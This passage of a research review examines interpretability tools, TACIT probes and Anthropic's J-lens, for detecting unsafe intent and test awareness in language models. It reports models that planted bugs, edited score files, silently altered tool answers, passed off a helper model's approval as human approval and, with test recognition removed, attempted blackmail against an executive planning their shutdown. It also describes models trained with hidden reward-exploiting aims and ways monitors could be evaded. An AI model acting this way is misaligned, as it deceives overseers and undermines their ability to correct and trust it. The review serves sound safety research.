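|---|---|---|
| Best existing guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, single-layer probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers combined | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The existing guard's figures differ slightly between the columns because the test data differ. The probe's lead over this guard falls from 18.4 points to 1.5 when the probe is trained without examples from the test set. Much of what it learns must therefore be specific to each set, such as typical tools or the style of the records. On TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, the probe's score falls from 77.5 to 41.7.

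TACIT also does not show where an agent decides to act. The model it probes reads a finished record, as an outside observer would. That model's middle layers may represent an unauthorised payment as unsafe even if the agent that made the payment never did. To study the agent's decision, researchers would have to record the agent's hidden states just before the tool call and test whether changing them changes what the agent does.

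### Safety judgements in the J-space

Anthropic's work with the J-lens, which ranks words by how strongly a hidden state disposes the model to say them, comes closer to this. Its researchers recorded models' hidden states as the models worked and, in some experiments, edited those states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* locates the useful readings between about 38% and 92% of the way up the model, a band it calls the workspace.

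The start of this band also shows up in a test that doesn't use the J-lens, so it isn't just a result of how the lens works. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the hidden state changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it lay close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a test of this kind in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited. The experiment used only country names, though, so a judgement about danger could settle at a different depth.

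Safety-relevant judgements can appear while the model is still reading. In one example, a user mentions having taken a painkiller and says "all my pain is gone". When the dose was dangerously high, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the word "is", 58% of the way through the model's layers. When the dose was normal, it showed "safely" and "safe". The same pattern appeared in a set of ten prompts about hazards that the user hadn't noticed.

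The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, gave similar responses when tested, but the words for danger typically didn't rank highly until it began to respond. A model can therefore produce a warning without the early judgement, by forming the judgement once it starts responding.

### What the audits found

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to six cases from tests of Anthropic's models, most of them from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6.

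| Model | What the model did | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Declined to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down | leverage, threat, survival, fake, fictional |
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored fabricated search results and reported invented ones | fake, injection, fraud |
| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a software bug and planted one to report | panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6 | Edited a score file instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |
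| Opus 4.6 | Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and didn't mention it | hiding, secret |
| Opus 4.6 | Had a helper model approve an action and treated this as human approval | fake, fraud, unsafe |

Some of these words appeared before the model had written anything similar. In the third case, "panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", when its text didn't yet mention deception. In the fifth case, the final answer was correct, so a user who saw only that answer would have no reason to be suspicious.

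The researchers selected these cases as examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the lens gives a useful warning or a false one. The lens also produces many words to choose from. The top ten words in 50 layers at each of 1,000 positions, for example, make 500,000 entries. A few alarming words are likely to turn up among them even if the model is doing nothing wrong, especially when the text is about security or fraud.

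A word can also appear for an innocent reason. In the fifth case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. A reader who knew what happened later could easily mistake the word for evidence of a plan to conceal something.

### Removing the recognition of a test

The blackmail scenario is the only one of the six in which the team tested whether the words affected the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 was acting as an email assistant, and the messages revealed an executive's affair and the plan to shut the model down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised that the situation was staged. The team removed a set of word vectors related to tests and fiction from the workspace layers, and ran six versions of the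 scenario 30 times each.

| | Normal | Test-related content removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The change in behaviour is too large to be luck. If the true rate had been 7% all along, the chance of seeing no attempts in 180 independent runs would be about two in a million. In most runs the model still declined and gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test.

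The first row shows that the model wrote down its suspicion before acting in 71% of the normal runs, where anyone who read its reasoning would have seen it. The lens added an earlier warning in those runs, and possibly a warning in some of the others.

The result also leaves open how the model's suspicion affected its decision. The team removed the test-related vectors at every position, including while the model was reasoning in text. These vectors dispose the model to say words such as "fake", so it isn't surprising that it stopped writing about tests. It may then have attempted blackmail because its written reasoning no longer contained the sentence "this is a test", rather than because it had lost an unwritten judgement that it was being tested. The team could distinguish these explanations by removing the vectors only while the model reads the emails, or by keeping the written reasoning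 fixed.

The published experiment compares runs with and without the removal. A control condition that removed the same number of unrelated words would help rule out general damage, although the ethical arguments in most of the altered runs suggest that the model's reasoning was still coherent.

A different method gives some support. One feature responded to both hoaxes and the blackmail prompt, and suppressing it reduced the number of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 28 in 50 to 10 in 50.

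### Can the lens detect suspicion at scale?

If models behave better when they suspect a test, good test results are less reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. The paper also cites a warning that probes meant to detect this suspicion may instead detect the prompt's format.

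Gurnee and colleagues built a score from the J-lens: the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. They compared it with natural-language autoencoders, which translate hidden states into sentences. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6's audit transcripts as showing unspoken suspicion. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of 594 other positions with an AUC of 0.853.

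This is well above chance, but suspicion was rare in these transcripts, so false alarms would be a problem. Suppose a threshold selected 80% of the flagged positions and 25% of the rest. Across all 94,000 positions, it would select about 158 flagged ones and more than 23,000 others. Such a monitor could help people decide which transcripts to read first, but a single high score would be weak evidence of suspicion.

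The comparison also relies on the autoencoders' outputs being correct. In an online comment, Viswanath quotes Neel Nanda as saying he is not confident enough in those tools to trust the "ground truth" in the case studies. Viswanath's own tests were more encouraging. In them, an autoencoder named artificially inserted concepts and produced no false positives in four controls. But a suspicion that arises naturally may be harder to identify than an inserted one.

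Other checks don't depend on the autoencoders. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the J-lens score fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude, so a low score can't show that the model believes a situation is real.

### Two models trained to misbehave

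A fairer test of an auditing tool uses a model with a known problem. Gurnee et al. tested two such models, which their colleagues had trained to misbehave for research purposes.

The first model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its training began with documents describing ways to cheat, continued with reinforcement learning on coding, and ended with safety training that only partly fixed the problem. The team gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made each response start with "I". At that word, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", even for a request to check credit-card numbers. The J-lens showed almost none of these words in a comparison model without this training.

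The words were already common after the first stage, before the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect the subject of its training documents. Reinforcement learning made the signal stronger and safety training weakened it, so it did follow the misbehaviour to some extent. But a model trained on documents about fraud that had never learned to commit it might give a similar reading, and an auditor would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

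The second model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden aim, or in the logit lens results for the same positions in the second model.

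The researchers knew which words to count because they knew the hidden aim. Most of the top words at the same positions were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "prompt". It is less clear whether an auditor without that knowledge would notice "reward" and "bias" and work out what they meant. Both experiments only read the hidden states, so they don't show that removing these words would stop the cheating or the chocolate.

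In another experiment, the model's behaviour usually didn't follow the J-lens reading. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", possibly an objection, appeared strongly in the J-lens right after the forced choice, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

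### Changing behaviour by training reflections

Counterfactual reflection training tests the link between readings and behaviour from the other direction. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then teaching it what to say when someone asks it to reflect should change how it acts when no one asks. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

1. They took ten thousand tasks, let the model work on each one, and stopped it at a random turn.
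2. They added a question that asked it to reflect, such as what the most honest next action would be.
3. They had the original model write a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then deleted the principles from the example.
4. They trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any of the work that came before.

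During testing, no one asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and then had to summarise its progress. The other gave the model 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by overstating a client's legal risk to raise the fee. Another language model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

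Training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on the first test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the second. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens while the model read the test prompts.

In both the original and the trained model, the team then removed the vectors for ethics-related words that had become more active, 176 on the first test and 63 on the second.

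| Test | Model | Score normally | Score with the words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planted bugs | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive roles | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, the removal eliminated nearly all of the improvement but had no effect on the original model, so general damage is unlikely to explain the loss. This is the study's strongest evidence that content in the workspace layers drives safety-relevant behaviour.

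The second test gave a less clear result. Removing the words raised the trained model's dishonesty score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10. The trained model still scored better by 0.25, compared with 0.33 normally, so about three quarters of its advantage didn't depend on the removed words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this part may depend on other words or on changes that the lens doesn't detect.

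Even on the first test, the vectors may have partly affected how the model worded its answer. A model that admits it planted a bug is likely to use words such as "honestly" or "truth", so removing the vectors for those words could make an admission harder to express, whether or not the model had already decided to make one. The team could test this by removing the vectors only while the model reads the transcript, not while it writes.

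### How a judgement reaches the response

If a model recognises a danger while reading the prompt, attention heads have to carry that recognition to the positions where the model generates its response. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to find heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and accurately. The top 1% of heads were mostly in the first half of the workspace layers.

When the team switched these heads off, the model's ability to name a concept inserted into its hidden states fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers caused no such drop. In ordinary text, switching off these heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the other heads, so its general abilities were mostly intact.

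This is better evidence of a route than the attention measures in the fake-news study, because it shows both what the heads copy and what happens when they are switched off. But the inserted concepts were arbitrary words, so to connect the heads to a safety decision, the team would have to switch them off in a case like the blackmail scenario and see whether the model still behaved as if it were being tested.

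### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic conducted all the audits on its own models, which outsiders can't inspect. It chose the cases, had access to the hidden states and has a commercial interest in showing that its models can be monitored. It has also published the failures, released code for the method and helped build a public demonstration on open models.

The invited commentaries are favourable but are not independent confirmation. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of hidden thoughts one of the paper's most extraordinary. Their expertise is in human consciousness, and they wrote after several rounds of discussion with one of Anthropic's researchers. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes that the method finds something significant and helps make models safer, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results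 are known.

Outside replications, such as Nanda's weak but positive result on an open Qwen model, mainly support the method itself. *JLence*, one person's reconstruction of the method, runs on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its numerical checks show that the code calculates the lens correctly, but they don't show that the word "fake" reveals a suspicion.

A more useful replication of the safety claims would start with one team training an open model to pursue a secret aim. A second team, not told the aim, would try to identify it with the lens, with a probe and by questioning the model. Including some models with no secret aim would show how often each method raises a false alarm.

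### What internal readings add to the chain of thought

In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which means that someone reading the model's reasoning is less likely to detect misbehaviour. Internal readings could help because they don't rely on the model writing down its intentions, and the J-lens, once built, needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

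If models write down less of their reasoning, they may have to hold more of it in their hidden states, as Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do when it solved mathematics problems without written working. Shorter chains could therefore make the text less useful for monitoring and the layers more useful.

How much a second monitor adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of misbehaviour, and one that reads the hidden states misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, 10% escapes both. But if the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, the total stays at 20%. The blackmail results don't show how much the mistakes would overlap, because the model usually stated its suspicion in text as well.

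Monitoring the J-space and reading the model's written reasoning may miss some of the same behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might become automatic and bypass the J-space, as tracking line lengths does. Such a habit might not need written reasoning either. TACIT-style probes can detect patterns with no obvious name, but they need labelled examples and are much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data.

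Single words also leave out relationships that a written chain of reasoning would state. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor the J-lens and asked it to check 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking. In four of six cases, this auditor did about as well as one with autoencoders. In a fifth case, the model had seen a formula that rewarded even numbers, then answered a request for an odd number with 42. The lens showed "reward", but the auditor couldn't tell whether the model knew it was exploiting the formula or suspected a test. The auditor scored 4.5 out of 10, compared with 10 for the auditor that had full sentences.

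Lens readings can suggest where to intervene. If the chain of thought describes a routine task while the lens shows "manipulation", a researcher can remove that content from the hidden states and run the model again, as Anthropic did in the blackmail scenario. This requires access to those states, so for a closed model such as Astra, only OpenAI and evaluators it gives access to could do it.

Developers would also have to be careful about training on the readings. Reflection training shows that a developer can change which words appear in the J-space, and in that experiment the behaviour improved too. But if developers penalised a model whenever "fake" or "secretly" appeared, the model could learn to represent the same plan in a form that the lens doesn't detect.
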